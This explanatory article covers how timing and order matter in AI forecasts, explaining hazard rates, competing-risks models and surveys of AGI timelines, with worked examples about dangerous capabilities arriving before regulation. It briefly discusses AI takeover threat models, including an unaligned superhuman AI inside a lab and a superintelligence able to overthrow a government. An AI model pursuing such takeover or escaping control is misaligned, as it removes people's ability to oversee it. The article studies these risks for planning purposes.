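# Timing and order of events in AI scenarios

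## Why is it not enough to know that something will probably happen?

An AI scenario describes one way in which artificial intelligence, and the people and institutions around it, might develop. Researchers in economics and public policy wrote scenarios long before anyone applied them to AI. *From Prediction to Foresight* (2025) describes them as plausible, narrative-driven models of the future. Each starts from different assumptions, which gives planners a range of futures to consider. Public debate about AI often focuses instead on the probability of a single event, such as a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by 2047. That forecast can be good and still be of little use to a government or a safety researcher, who also needs to know what else will have happened by then.

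### Probabilities by a date

The 50 percent figure is the chance that an event will have happened by a given year. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) explains that an ideal forecaster would have such a probability for every year, and that these would form a rising curve. To find points on the curve, an interviewer can name a year and ask for the probability, or name a probability and ask for the year, and the two methods should give matching answers.

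Forecasts of when an event will happen can depend on how the question is asked. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in the fall of 2023 about "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half were given fixed years and asked for probabilities, and they put the 50 percent point 34 years away. The other half were given fixed probabilities and asked for years, and they put it 17 years away. Grace and colleagues do not know which framing is more accurate, so they gave both equal weight, which produced a 50 percent chance by 2047 and a 10 percent chance by 2027. When they asked other respondents about automating every occupation instead of every task, the 50 percent date was 2116, although the two events look nearly identical.

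The exact wording of questions matters as much in newer surveys. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts that a panel made in April and May 2026. It defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance of AGI before 2100 and a median year of 2050 if it does come. The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 40 percent, not 50, and the chance by 2039 is about 20 percent. These figures are rough because they combine medians from separate questions. The panel was also strictly forecasting when more than half of its members would agree that AGI exists, which could happen well after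 someone builds it.

The forecasts may also be inaccurate. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Benjamin Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of forecasting geopolitical questions, had expected much slower progress than occurred. AI experts were more accurate but also underestimated progress, and only the heads of AI companies tended to be too optimistic.

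Even an accurate forecast loses a lot when people reduce it to one year. In *Broad timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) says that most people hear a named year as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining". He gives the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster with a reputation for expecting advanced AI soon. Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks is 2028, yet he gives only a 27 percent chance of its arriving by then. His median is 2030, and his 80 percent interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050.

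A full curve fixes that problem, but it doesn't help much with another. An official who learns that an event has a 20 percent chance learns very little about whether any particular policy would change that chance. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) think this problem has led decision-makers to neglect forecasts.

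### Two forecasts of 60 percent

Suppose careful forecasters agree that there is a 60 percent chance that, by the end of 2035, some developer will have built an AI system with a certain dangerous capability, such as guiding an untrained person through making a biological weapon. They also agree that there is a 60 percent chance that governments will have a binding rule on such systems in force by then. These two forecasts are not enough to work out how likely it is that the capability will arrive with no rule in place.

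Suppose a capability and a rule governing it each have a 60 percent chance of arriving. In 100 equally likely futures, both might arrive in the same 60 and neither in the other 40. If the rule comes in 2029 and the capability in 2033 in all 60, the chance that the capability arrives unregulated is zero. With the dates reversed, the chance is 60 percent. The two forecasts are consistent with both cases and with any probability in between.

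| Arrangement of the 100 futures | Both by 2035 | Capability only | Rule only | Neither | Capability arrives with no rule in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same futures, rule always first | 60 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Same futures, capability always first | 60 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 60 |
| Unrelated events, either equally likely to be first | 36 | 24 | 24 | 16 | 42 |

The top two rows look the same at the end of 2035, because every future with the capability also has the rule by then. In the second row, though, people have lived through four years without the rule. Counting only the 40 futures in which the rule never comes would also set the ceiling too low, at 40 percent, because it leaves out the danger from rules that arrive late.

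More detailed curves won't necessarily narrow the range by much. Each event's curve would look almost the same whether the rule came one month before the capability in every future or one month after it. The curves don't show how the events are related, and they probably are, since a frightening capability can push a legislature to act and a rule can slow developers down. The 42 percent in the bottom row is therefore only one more assumption.

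The right advice depends on whether the rule or the capability comes first. If the rule nearly always comes first, effort should go into making it a good rule and enforcing it. If the capability nearly always comes first, a rough rule in 2028, or safeguards that companies can adopt without waiting for a law, would be much more useful than a well-drafted rule in 2033.

### Three ways to add time and order

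A **hazard rate** is the chance per unit of time that an event happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Ord splits Kokotajlo's forecast by US presidential term: 28 percent for the current term, 35 percent for the next, 13 percent for the one after that and 24 percent for everything later. If the AI in the forecast does not arrive in the current term, the chance that it arrives in the next is 35 in 72, or about 49 percent. If it does not arrive in that term either, the chance for the third is 13 in 37, or about 35 percent. A president who took office in 2033 without such AI having arrived would therefore face a higher risk than the current one. Tom Davidson's estimate of an 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036, which Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains, also assumes that AGI has not yet arrived.

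A **sequence** is a set of events with a stated order, with or without dates. The events are often milestones, which are defined levels of AI capability whose arrival observers can date. Sarma and colleagues separate the first existence of a capability, probably inside the company that developed it, from its wide deployment and from its measurable effects on society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may then both be right. The gaps between these stages can be long or short. Gains in US manufacturing productivity trailed the adoption of electricity by two to four decades, but ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. A sequence lets a planner tie a decision to an event instead of a year. For example, Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners give up assumptions that depend on slow progress once AI automates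 more than half of AI research.

A **narrative scenario** is a written story of one possible future, usually with dates, in which each event leads to the next. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and others published in 2025. This form is suited to asking what chain of decisions might lead from the present to a particular future, because the writer has to give a reason for every step. The writer also has to leave out almost everything. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (2025), a review of the method, quotes the judgment that scenarios are "always selective and political". Some are openly political. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group behind *AI 2027* published an essay in July 2026 that calls for delaying superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until 2040. That date is the group's goal, not its prediction.

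### The events that need ordering

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Building one takes so much compute (processing power and the hardware that supplies it) that only a few developers can afford it for now. The Council on Foreign Relations surveyed 350 experts, and 46 percent expected the ability to develop frontier capabilities to remain in a few hands in 2035, while 54 percent expected it to spread to dozens of states and other groups. A rule that relies on inspecting a few companies has to take effect while only a few can build these models.

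The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers the model learned in training, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. The developer cannot recall the copies. A rule restricting access to a dangerous open-weight model therefore has to come before the release, because a rule that came a week later would be mostly ineffective.

AI can do some or all of the work of AI research. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of the technical literature, cites an Anthropic essay that describes the stages in order. Before 2023, people wrote all the code. Then chatbots helped them write it, and later agents began to carry out coding tasks on their own. Agents now also hand work to other agents. In the last stage, AI would design and train its own successor. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that in an April 2026 comparison of AI research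 decisions, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 percent of the time, against 50 percent for the company's 2025 models. It also cites Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's forecast of a 60 percent chance that some AI system could build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. Even if that forecast is right, it leaves open whether any law on such systems will exist by then.

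Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals people intend, including when nobody is checking. Much of the argument about the order of events concerns whether alignment methods will be ready before the systems that need them.

### The last date for useful action

Even someone who could date all of these events correctly would not know when to act without also knowing how long the response takes. If a dangerous capability arrives in 2033 and a rule takes three years to draft, pass and enforce, work on the rule must begin by 2030.

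*The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (Kokotajlo, 2020) makes a stronger version of this point. Kokotajlo argues that people planning careers around AI risk should count the years until the point of no return, when those trying to reduce the risk lose most of their ability to do so. They tend to count the years until AIs hold political control of the world, which may come years later. In one of his examples, a superhuman AI is still locked inside its developer's systems, but nobody knows how to align it, rivals will soon build their own, and there is no time left to persuade them of the danger. In another, weak and narrow AIs have spread through the economy and earn so much money that slowing down has become politically impossible. In the last, which involves hardly any advanced AI, persuasion tools have damaged public reasoning so badly that no government or AI project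 will take the risk seriously.

In the second and third cases, the deadline for passing a law depends on politics, so it can't be calculated by subtracting three years of drafting time from 2033, when the capability arrives. Opposition to a rule may grow as the industry grows, and a law that was feasible in 2027 may no longer be feasible in 2030, even though the capability is still three years away.

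The phrase "point of no return" sounds more exact than it is, because the point depends on who is acting and what they can do. A legislature that needs two years to pass a law runs out of time long before a company that can switch off its own model in an afternoon. Kokotajlo also allows that influence may decline gradually over several years and may already be declining, in which case any single date is a simplification.

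Waiting also has an advantage, since people who act later know more about the systems they are dealing with. The size of this advantage depends on whether the uncertainty will shrink in time. Ord thinks it very probably won't shrink until the events are upon us, when only crude responses will be possible.

But slow work can still be worth doing when the deadline might come early. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real effect, counting from planning until enough people have read it. He puts the chance of transformative AI (roughly, AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that doubles the pace of science) within those five years at about one in five, so the book keeps around 80 percent of its value. With a single project and a single deadline, the calculation needs only the probability that the deadline arrives by a given date. The 80 percent assumes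 that the deadline is the arrival of transformative AI. If Kokotajlo is right that people can lose their influence years before that, the true figure is lower.

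## How does a hazard rate say when an event will come?

A hazard rate can change from year to year, so it can show when within a period the risk is highest. Ord's one-in-five chance of transformative AI within five years doesn't show this. The risk could be the same every year, or it could be tiny until 2029 and high afterwards. The one-in-five figure is enough to discount the value of a book by a fifth, but it doesn't help much with deciding when in those five years to have a safeguard ready, or what to believe in 2031 if nothing has happened.

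### Turning a rate into a probability

Let S(t), the survival probability, be the chance that the event has not happened by time t. The name comes from medical statistics, where the event is often a death. The probability by a date is then 1 − S(t). Let f(t) be the chance per unit of time that the event happens at t, judged from today. The hazard rate divides this by the chance of reaching t without the event:

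h(t) = f(t) / S(t)

The cumulative hazard H(t) is the hazard added up from now until t (an integral, if the rate changes continuously). It leads back to the probability:

S(t) = e^(−H(t)), so the probability by time t is 1 − e^(−H(t))

The exponential appears because the hazard at each moment applies only if the event hasn't happened yet. Suppose an event has a 1 percent chance of happening each month. The chance of getting through twelve months without it is 0.99^12, or 0.886, so the probability that it happens within a year is 11.4 percent. A hazard rate of 0.01 a month gives a cumulative hazard of 0.12 over a year, and a probability of 1 − e^(−0.12), or 11.3 percent. Adding up the monthly chances gives 12 percent, which is close enough. Over ten years, adding gives an impossible 120 percent, while the correct probability is about 70 percent.

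Taking a logarithm converts a probability back into a hazard rate. If an event has a 50 percent chance of happening within five years, the survival probability S is 0.5 and the cumulative hazard H is −ln(0.5), or 0.693. If the hazard rate is constant over the five years, it is 0.139 a year, which gives a 12.9 percent chance in any single year if the event hasn't already happened. A hazard rate can be larger than 1 because it is a rate, not a probability. At 2 a year, the event has a 15 percent chance of happening in the next month and an 86 percent chance of happening in the next year.

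### Three forecasts of 50 percent in five years

Three forecasters could all give an event a 50 percent chance of happening within five years and still disagree about its chances over other periods. In the table, one hazard stays constant, one rises in proportion to elapsed time, and one falls as 1/(5 + t), where t is the number of years from now.

| Hazard | Rate now, per year | Rate after five years | Chance in the first year | Chance in years six to ten, if nothing has happened by then |
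|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.139 | 0.139 | 13% | 50% |
| Rising | 0 | 0.277 | 3% | 88% |
| Falling | 0.2 | 0.1 | 17% | 33% |

If five years pass without the event, the forecaster with the constant hazard still expects an even chance of it in the next five years, just as they did at the start. The forecaster with the rising hazard should be more worried than before, because the event now has an even chance of arriving within about two years. For the forecaster with the falling hazard, it has an even chance of arriving within ten years.

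The quiet years wouldn't show which forecaster was right, because all three had put the chance of quiet years at 50 percent. Someone who thought the three forecasts equally plausible at the start should still think so, and should put the chance for the next five years at 57 percent, the average of the last column. To tell the forecasts apart, an observer would need evidence about what drives the hazard.

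### Davidson's prior

A hazard can fall simply because past attempts have failed. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, used this idea to forecast AGI for the foundation Open Philanthropy. Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and had since heard only how much effort was going into the field and that nobody had built AGI. He then asked what that person should have believed in 2021 about when AGI would come.

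Davidson began with a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, treating each year as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success and assuming beforehand that every value of that chance is equally likely. After n failures and no successes, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(n + 2). With 64 failed years, that is 1/66 for the next year and about 20 percent by 2036. But the rule also gives a 50 percent chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91 percent within the first ten, which is absurdly high for an ambitious research project.

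So Davidson let the first-year chance, p, be much lower than one half. The chance in the next year, after n years without success, is then

1 / (n + 1/p)

Davidson's central value for p was 1/300, based on rough comparisons with other kinds of project, including 11 ambitious technologies that took a median of 75 years to complete. After 64 failures, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(64 + 300) = 1/364, or about 0.27 percent. The chance of failing in all sixteen years to 2036 is the product of the yearly chances of failing, 363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379, which equals 363/379, or 95.8 percent. The chance of AGI by 2036 is therefore about 4 percent.

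In this calculation, 64 years of failure lowered the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/364. Someone who expected the project to take centuries learns little from a few decades of failure, so a very low forecast has to come mostly from the starting value. How fast the chance falls with each failure is also an assumption. In Epoch AI's example, 100 failures cut a first-year chance of 1/100 to 1/200 under the formula above, but only to 1/110 under a version that assumes more confidence in the starting value.

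Davidson's overall estimate of 8 percent by 2036 also allowed for measures of effort other than years. In a review of published forecasts, Epoch AI listed the method as giving a 6 percent chance by 2030 and a median after 2100. The combined judgments of forecasters in the same review gave 25 percent by 2030 and a median of 2045. Davidson left out all evidence about how close AI systems were to AGI, and thought in 2021 that this made the near-term figures too high. As of late 2026, leaving out that evidence makes them much too low.

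### Why the hazard might peak

Davidson also tried models in which researchers have to complete several steps one after another. In these models, the chance of success in the next year starts very low, rises to a peak and slowly declines. Today, people who expect a peak usually argue instead that compute can't keep growing as fast as it has.

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, made this argument in a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). Developers had been multiplying the compute they used to train their best models by more than four each year, and most progress had come from that. At fourfold growth, a training run would use 1,024 times as much compute after five years. Falling hardware prices would offset some of the cost. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin, 2026), puts the fall in the price of compute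 at about 30 percent a year over the past decade. At that rate, a developer that spent $1 billion on one training run would need to spend about $170 billion on the larger run five years later. Patel expected limits on chips, power and money to end this growth around 2030. He concluded that "the yearly probability of AGI craters" then, because progress would depend mostly on better algorithms, where researchers would already have made the easy discoveries.

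Slower growth in training compute can lower the hazard. As a made-up example, suppose every doubling of compute brings a 5 percent chance of AGI. If compute grows fourfold a year, it doubles twice a year, so the yearly chance is almost 10 percent. If growth slows to one doubling every two years, the yearly chance drops to about 2.5 percent, even though the chance per doubling is the same.

The argument about supply still looks sound. Wiblin repeated it in July 2026, noting that the world's available compute was tripling every year while the number of machines that print advanced chips was growing by only 20 percent a year. AI companies have made up some of the difference by taking chips and memory that would otherwise have gone into phones and computers, and by 2030 there will be much less left to take. But nobody has been able to test whether progress slows when compute stops growing, because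 it hasn't stopped. Todd predicted in March 2025 that the main drivers of progress would keep working through 2028, and in October 2026 he found that all of them still were.

The claim that algorithms will improve slowly after 2030 is now the weaker part of the argument. Patel has changed position on the date and, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), expects AI systems to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. If AI systems do the research, better algorithms might make up for slower growth in compute, but the systems might also run short of chips for their experiments. Wiblin thinks a company that replaced all its researchers with AI might only double its pace, or might go 10 or 20 times faster.

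The peak therefore depends on what has happened by 2030. If AI still can't do AI research on its own in 2031, the yearly chance of AGI will probably be lower than it was in 2028. If it can, the chance of superintelligence in 2031 could be higher than in any year before.

### How wide should the distribution be?

In *Broad timelines*, published in March 2026, Ord argues for spreading probability very widely over when transformative AI will arrive. Ord's median is 2038, with an 80 percent interval from 3 to 100 years away. One reason for the wide spread is that well-informed people continue to disagree. Someone with a narrow range has to believe that their equally competent colleagues are very unlikely to see things more clearly, although they must do so about half the time.

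Ord's other reason is that individual forecasters, including Kokotajlo, give wide ranges. In 2023, Kokotajlo, the researcher Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI who expects a longer wait, forecast when AI could replace 99 percent of fully remote jobs. Ord observes that their three curves had the same shape, stretched by different amounts, and overlapped heavily. Kokotajlo's curve has since moved later and Erdil's earlier. Ord also found that every 80 percent interval in a set of leading forecasts that Epoch AI compiled in 2023 was at least 50 years wide.

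The figures Ord gives, converted to average hazard rates, show the shape that the two forecasts share. The rates are approximate, and the forecasts are about slightly different events.

| Forecast | Period | Chance in the period, if not before | Average hazard per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | March 2026 to January 2029 | 28% | 0.12 |
| Kokotajlo | January 2029 to January 2033 | 49% | 0.17 |
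| Kokotajlo | January 2033 to January 2037 | 35% | 0.11 |
| Ord | First three years | 10% | 0.04 |
| Ord | Next two years | 11% | 0.06 |
| Ord | 2031 to 2038 | 38% | 0.07 |
| Ord | 2038 to about 2126 | 80% | 0.02 |

Both hazards rise and then fall. The risk per year is slightly lower for a president taking office in 2033 than for the current one, and the total risk is higher only because the current term had less than three years left to run.

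*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the group behind *AI 2027*, makes the strongest case that Ord's range is now too wide. Much of the uncertainty in any forecast came from not knowing whether AI would speed up its own development. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, spent three months at Anthropic and judged that the company was making progress about twice as fast as it historically had. METR guessed that AI was responsible for around 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues all now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a deliberate slowdown. Patel also cites Anthropic's report that Claude was leading more than 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February.

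Some forecasts have become much steeper as a result. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, gives a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down. That is a hazard rate of about 0.4 a year, more than ten times the average for Ord's first three years.

But METR is unsure of its estimate and would not be surprised by any speedup from 1.3 to 3 times. If automating AI research needs another four years of progress at the old pace, it would take about three years with a 1.3-times speedup and sixteen months with a 3-times speedup. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the shift toward earlier dates but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. Mowshowitz points out that past observations are noisy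 and that small changes in acceleration can move the date a long way.

Wiblin also lists several reasons to keep the long tail, including that nobody knows how many skills AI needs before it can improve itself without people. Training works best where a computer can check the answers, and it may not carry over to untidy work such as running a business. An AI system managing a café in Stockholm ran its bank balance down from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. Wiblin was speaking before METR's report, but that report measured progress on well-scoped tasks, so it doesn't settle whether the progress carries over to untidy work.

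Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that in late November Kokotajlo gave more than a 50 percent chance, and Erdil about 20 percent, of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would produce AI more competent than any human expert. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. In March, Ord had given only 10 percent to transformative AI in roughly the same period, which looks too low now that Erdil, a leading skeptic, gives 20 percent. The late 2026 evidence justifies moving probability into the next few years, but not ruling out the 2040s.

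### Danger from waiting and danger from moving

When the event is a disaster, the shape of the hazard affects whether it is better to hurry. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risk from step risk in *Superintelligence* (2014). A state risk comes from being in a certain condition and grows with the time spent in it. A step risk comes from making a transition, and going faster doesn't necessarily reduce it. A soldier camped within range of enemy guns faces a state risk and is safer leaving early. Crossing a minefield is a step risk, and running gives the soldier less time to look for mines.

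Hazard rates suit state risks well. If thieves have a 1 percent chance each month of stealing a company's model weights, the risk of theft is 11 percent over a year and about half that over six months. A single probability for the whole transition describes a step risk better. Bostrom regards the creation of superintelligence as mainly a step risk, because the danger depends on whether the first such system does what people want, and more time to prepare could lower that danger.

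Most real decisions involve both the risk of taking a step and the risk that builds up while people wait. If q is the risk of the step and λ is the constant hazard rate during a wait of T years, the chance of coming through safely is (1 − q) × e^(−λT). Suppose that waiting ten years exposes the world to other catastrophes at a rate of 0.005 a year, which reduces the chance of survival by about 5 percent. If preparation during the wait cuts the risk of the step from 20 percent to 10, the overall chance of survival rises from 80 percent to about 86, so waiting is better. If preparation cuts the risk only to 18 percent, the overall chance falls to about 78 percent, and going ahead without waiting is better. Nobody has good values for q, or for how much q would fall with time.

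### What a hazard rate leaves out

A hazard rate can fall because an observer learns that the problem is probably hard, or because progress itself becomes harder. Suppose AGI is equally likely to be an easy problem, with a 20 percent chance of success each year, or a hard one, with a 2 percent chance. The chance of success in the first year is 11 percent. After ten years of failure, the problem is much more likely to be the hard one, and the chance for the next year is 4 percent. The rate has fallen only because the observer's beliefs have changed. A shortage of chips could lower it by just as much. The rate alone doesn't show which explanation is right, so a government can't use it to tell whether more chips would bring AGI sooner.

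The steep forecasts from late 2026, Christiano's one in three and the 2027 date, also assume that nobody deliberately slows development. A forecast of what will happen has to include the chance that companies or governments will slow it, and that chance probably rises with the hazard of the event being forecast.

Davidson's rule needs a unit of effort, and the choice of unit has a large effect on the forecast. With calendar years, the central estimate for AGI by 2036 was 4 percent. Counting growth in the total number of years that researchers had worked raised it to 8 percent, and counting growth in compute raised it to 15 percent, because Davidson expected both to increase quickly. Calendar time is a natural unit for a law that takes three years to pass, but compute or research progress makes more sense for a forecast of AI capability. If the hazard rate is constant per unit of compute or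 research progress, the rate per calendar year will rise and fall with investment.

Separate hazard rates for several events don't show whether the events tend to happen together, and neither do separate probabilities that each will happen by a given date. For example, Epoch AI describes a model of when researchers will be able to simulate a whole human brain. The simulation requires sufficient computing power, funding, brain scanning and neuroscience, so it becomes possible when the last of these arrives. The model treats the four as independent, although better scanning would probably speed up neuroscience. If each has a 70 percent chance of being ready by some date, the chance that all four are ready is 24 percent if they are independent and 70 percent if they always arrive together.

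## How do you work out which of two events comes first?

A patient may be at risk of dying from several causes but can die only once. If heart disease kills someone, nobody learns when cancer would have done so. Engineers have the same problem with machines. *The marginal distributions of lifetime variables which right censor each other*, by Bedford and Meilijson, describes a machine that can fail in two ways and whose lifetime is the shorter of the two failure times. Medicine and engineering both use a method called competing risks. The method also works for events that aren't risks, such as the passing of a law, so "competing events" is a better name for AI scenarios. Competing events are two or more possible events, one of which may come first and change the chances of the others.

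### The chance that one event comes first

*Competing risks and the clinical community* has a diagram in which a patient starts in one state and can leave it along either of two arrows. Each event's hazard rate acts like a force pulling the patient along its arrow. In the AI version, the world starts with neither a dangerous capability nor a binding rule on it. Event A is the arrival of the capability, and event B is the arrival of the rule.

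For A to come first at time t, A has to happen at t, and B must not have happened yet. If the events are independent, the chance of this is A's density f(t) times B's survival probability S(t). Adding this up over all times gives the chance that A comes before B:

P(A before B) = ∫ f_A(t) × S_B(t) dt

With constant hazard rates a and b, the density is a × e^(−at) and the survival probability is e^(−bt). The integral then comes to a simple fraction:

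P(A before B) = a / (a + b)

The chance that A comes first and happens within T years is that fraction times the chance that at least one of the two events happens by then, 1 − e^(−(a + b)T).

Suppose, for illustration, that the capability has a hazard of 0.30 a year and the rule has a hazard of 0.15. The chance that the capability comes first is then 0.30/0.45, or two-thirds. There is an 89 percent chance that at least one arrives within five years, so the chance that the capability comes first within five years is about 60 percent. The chance that the rule comes first in that time is about 30 percent, and the chance that neither arrives is a little over 10 percent.

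Multiplying the probabilities at a fixed date understates the chance that the capability comes before the rule. At these rates, there is a 78 percent chance that the capability arrives within five years and a 47 percent chance that the rule does not, and multiplying them gives 37 percent. This leaves out the 23 percent of futures in which the capability comes first and the rule follows before the five years are up.

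*Estimation of the adjusted cause-specific cumulative probability using flexible regression models* explains that when several events compete, an event's probability no longer depends only on its own hazard. If legislators worked twice as fast and the rule's hazard rose to 0.30, the chance of the capability coming first would drop from two-thirds to one half, although nothing about AI had changed. If both hazards doubled, the chance would stay at two-thirds, so news that everything is moving faster needn't change the expected order.

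Real hazards change over time. If a rule takes three years to draft, pass and enforce, and nobody has started, its hazard is zero for those three years. The capability has a 59 percent chance of arriving in that time. If it doesn't, its chance of coming first is two-thirds, as before, so its overall chance of coming first rises to 86 percent.

### What happens after the first event

A rule can still arrive after the capability, whereas death ends a patient's record. When one event can follow another, medical researchers add more states to the model. *Estimating disease incidence rates and transition probabilities in elderly patients*, a study of fragility fractures, shows the competing-risks diagram next to one in which healthy people can fall ill and later die. The capability and the rule need four states: neither, capability only, rule only, and both. The table lists the transitions between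 them, with hazards per year.

| Arrow | Independent events | Capability triples the rule's hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Neither → capability only | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Neither → rule only | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Capability only → both | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Rule only → both | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The dangerous state is "capability only". With a constant hazard, the average time spent there is one divided by the hazard of leaving. If the events are independent, the average unprotected gap is 1/0.15, or 6.7 years. If the capability's arrival frightens legislators enough to triple the rule's hazard, the gap is 1/0.45, or 2.2 years. The chance that the capability comes first is two-thirds in both cases, because the hazards of leaving "neither" don't change.

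The result depends on the alarm lasting. If the rule's hazard triples for only one year and then returns to 0.15, the average gap is 5.1 years, not much better than with no reaction.

The same is true in the other direction. If the rule lowered the capability's hazard from 0.30 to 0.10, the average time from the rule to the capability would grow from 3.3 years to 10, but the chance of the rule coming first would still be one-third. Only something that acts before either event happens can change the order, such as a smaller accident that prompts legislators to start early.

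### How assuming independence misleads

If the capability's arrival triples the rule's hazard, the chance of having a rule within five years rises from 53 percent to 74 percent. A forecaster who knows only the 74 percent figure might convert it to a constant hazard of 0.27 per year, assume the events are independent, and calculate a 53 percent chance that the capability comes first. The true chance is 67 percent. The forecaster's estimate is too low because it treats rules that pass only because the capability has arrived as if they could have passed before it.

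Forecasts from a real panel have the same problem. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 25 percent chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, a 50 percent chance by 2030, and a 75 percent chance by 2034. The median expert also gave a 62 percent chance of a major AI-driven harm event, meaning at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, by 2050, and a 50 percent chance that the event, if it happens, happens by 2035.

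If these events were independent, the harm would come before the restriction in roughly one future in five. That is probably too low, because some panelists expected warning events to trigger protective rules. Part of the 50 percent may therefore come from futures in which the harm has already happened. The panel forecast each event separately by date, so its forecasts can't show how large that part is.

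Events can also be related without either causing the other. *Generic solution of the heterogeneity-induced competing risk problem in survival analysis* (2013) deals with hidden differences between patients, such as general frailty, that affect the risk of several causes of death at once. In AI, the hidden factor might be how hard the leading countries are racing. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that a race and a period of caution are equally likely, and nobody yet knows which is under way.

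| Situation | Capability's hazard | Rule's hazard | Chance the capability comes first | Average gap if it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.50 | 0.05 | 91% | 20 years |
| Caution | 0.10 | 0.25 | 29% | 4 years |
| Unknown, even chance of each | 0.30 at the start | 0.15 at the start | 60% | 16 years |
| Independent events | 0.30 | 0.15 | 67% | 6.7 years |

Someone who assumed that the timing of the capability and the rule were independent would slightly overestimate the chance that the capability comes first, and greatly underestimate how long the rule would then take to follow. Most futures in which the capability comes first are races, and in a race the rule arrives much later. If the capability arrived before the rule, that would be evidence of a race.

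### Why a record of first events can't settle it

Listing many past technologies and noting whether the danger or the rule came first, and when, can't show how the two events are related. Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, proved that for any such record, some set of completely independent events would have produced exactly the same one.

In the four-state table, for example, both columns have the same arrows out of "neither", so both would produce the same mix of first events at the same times, although the average gap is 6.7 years in one and 2.2 in the other. Tsiatis pointed out that when a model that assumes independence fits the data well, the fit is no evidence for the assumption. Researchers in his day often assumed independence and were pleased when their model fitted.

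Assuming independence can cause a large error. In one of Tsiatis's examples, an animal faces two related causes of death. If only one particular cause existed, the animal's chance of living past age 10 would be e^(−1), or 37 percent. A calculation that assumes independence but is otherwise flawless gives e^(−2), or 14 percent, from the observed deaths.

Without that assumption, the data allow only a range. In the illustration, the rule comes first within five years in 30 percent of futures, the capability comes first in 60 percent, and neither arrives in about 10 percent. The overall chance of a rule within five years could be as low as 30 percent, if no rule follows the capability in time, or as high as 90 percent, if one always does. *Nonparametric regression with dependent censoring or competing risks* (2026) describes bounds of this kind as wide and uninformative. According to *On the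 identifiability of copulas in bivariate competing risks models* (2013), even someone who knew each event's full curve couldn't work out how the two events are related.

Statisticians have found ways around the problem, but each needs extra information. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) showed that data on factors that influence the events can overturn Tsiatis's result in some widely used models. *Refutable Exclusion Restrictions in Competing Risks with Categorical Covariates* (2026) uses two such factors and assumes that each shifts only one event. For AI, a chip shortage might delay the capability without affecting legislators, and an election might change the chance of a rule without affecting research. However, a shortage that slowed AI might well make legislators feel less urgency, which would violate the assumption. The method includes a test that can show the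 assumption to be false, but there are too few AI capabilities and rules to run it.

One advantage AI has over medicine is that observers can keep watching after the first event. If a capability arrives before any rule, they can measure how long the rule takes to follow. But if a rule comes first and holds back a capability, nobody can observe when the capability would have arrived without the rule.

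### Forecasting "X before Y"

An organizer can ask forecasters directly which event will come first, instead of combining two separate forecasts. Forecasters can then account for how they think the events are related without having to put it into a formula. The best-known AI example is the Metaculus question *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output* (2018), which grew out of Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff, as recorded by the research group AI Impacts. In a slow takeoff, world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. In April 2025, users of Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, gave a 57 percent chance of the four-year doubling coming first.

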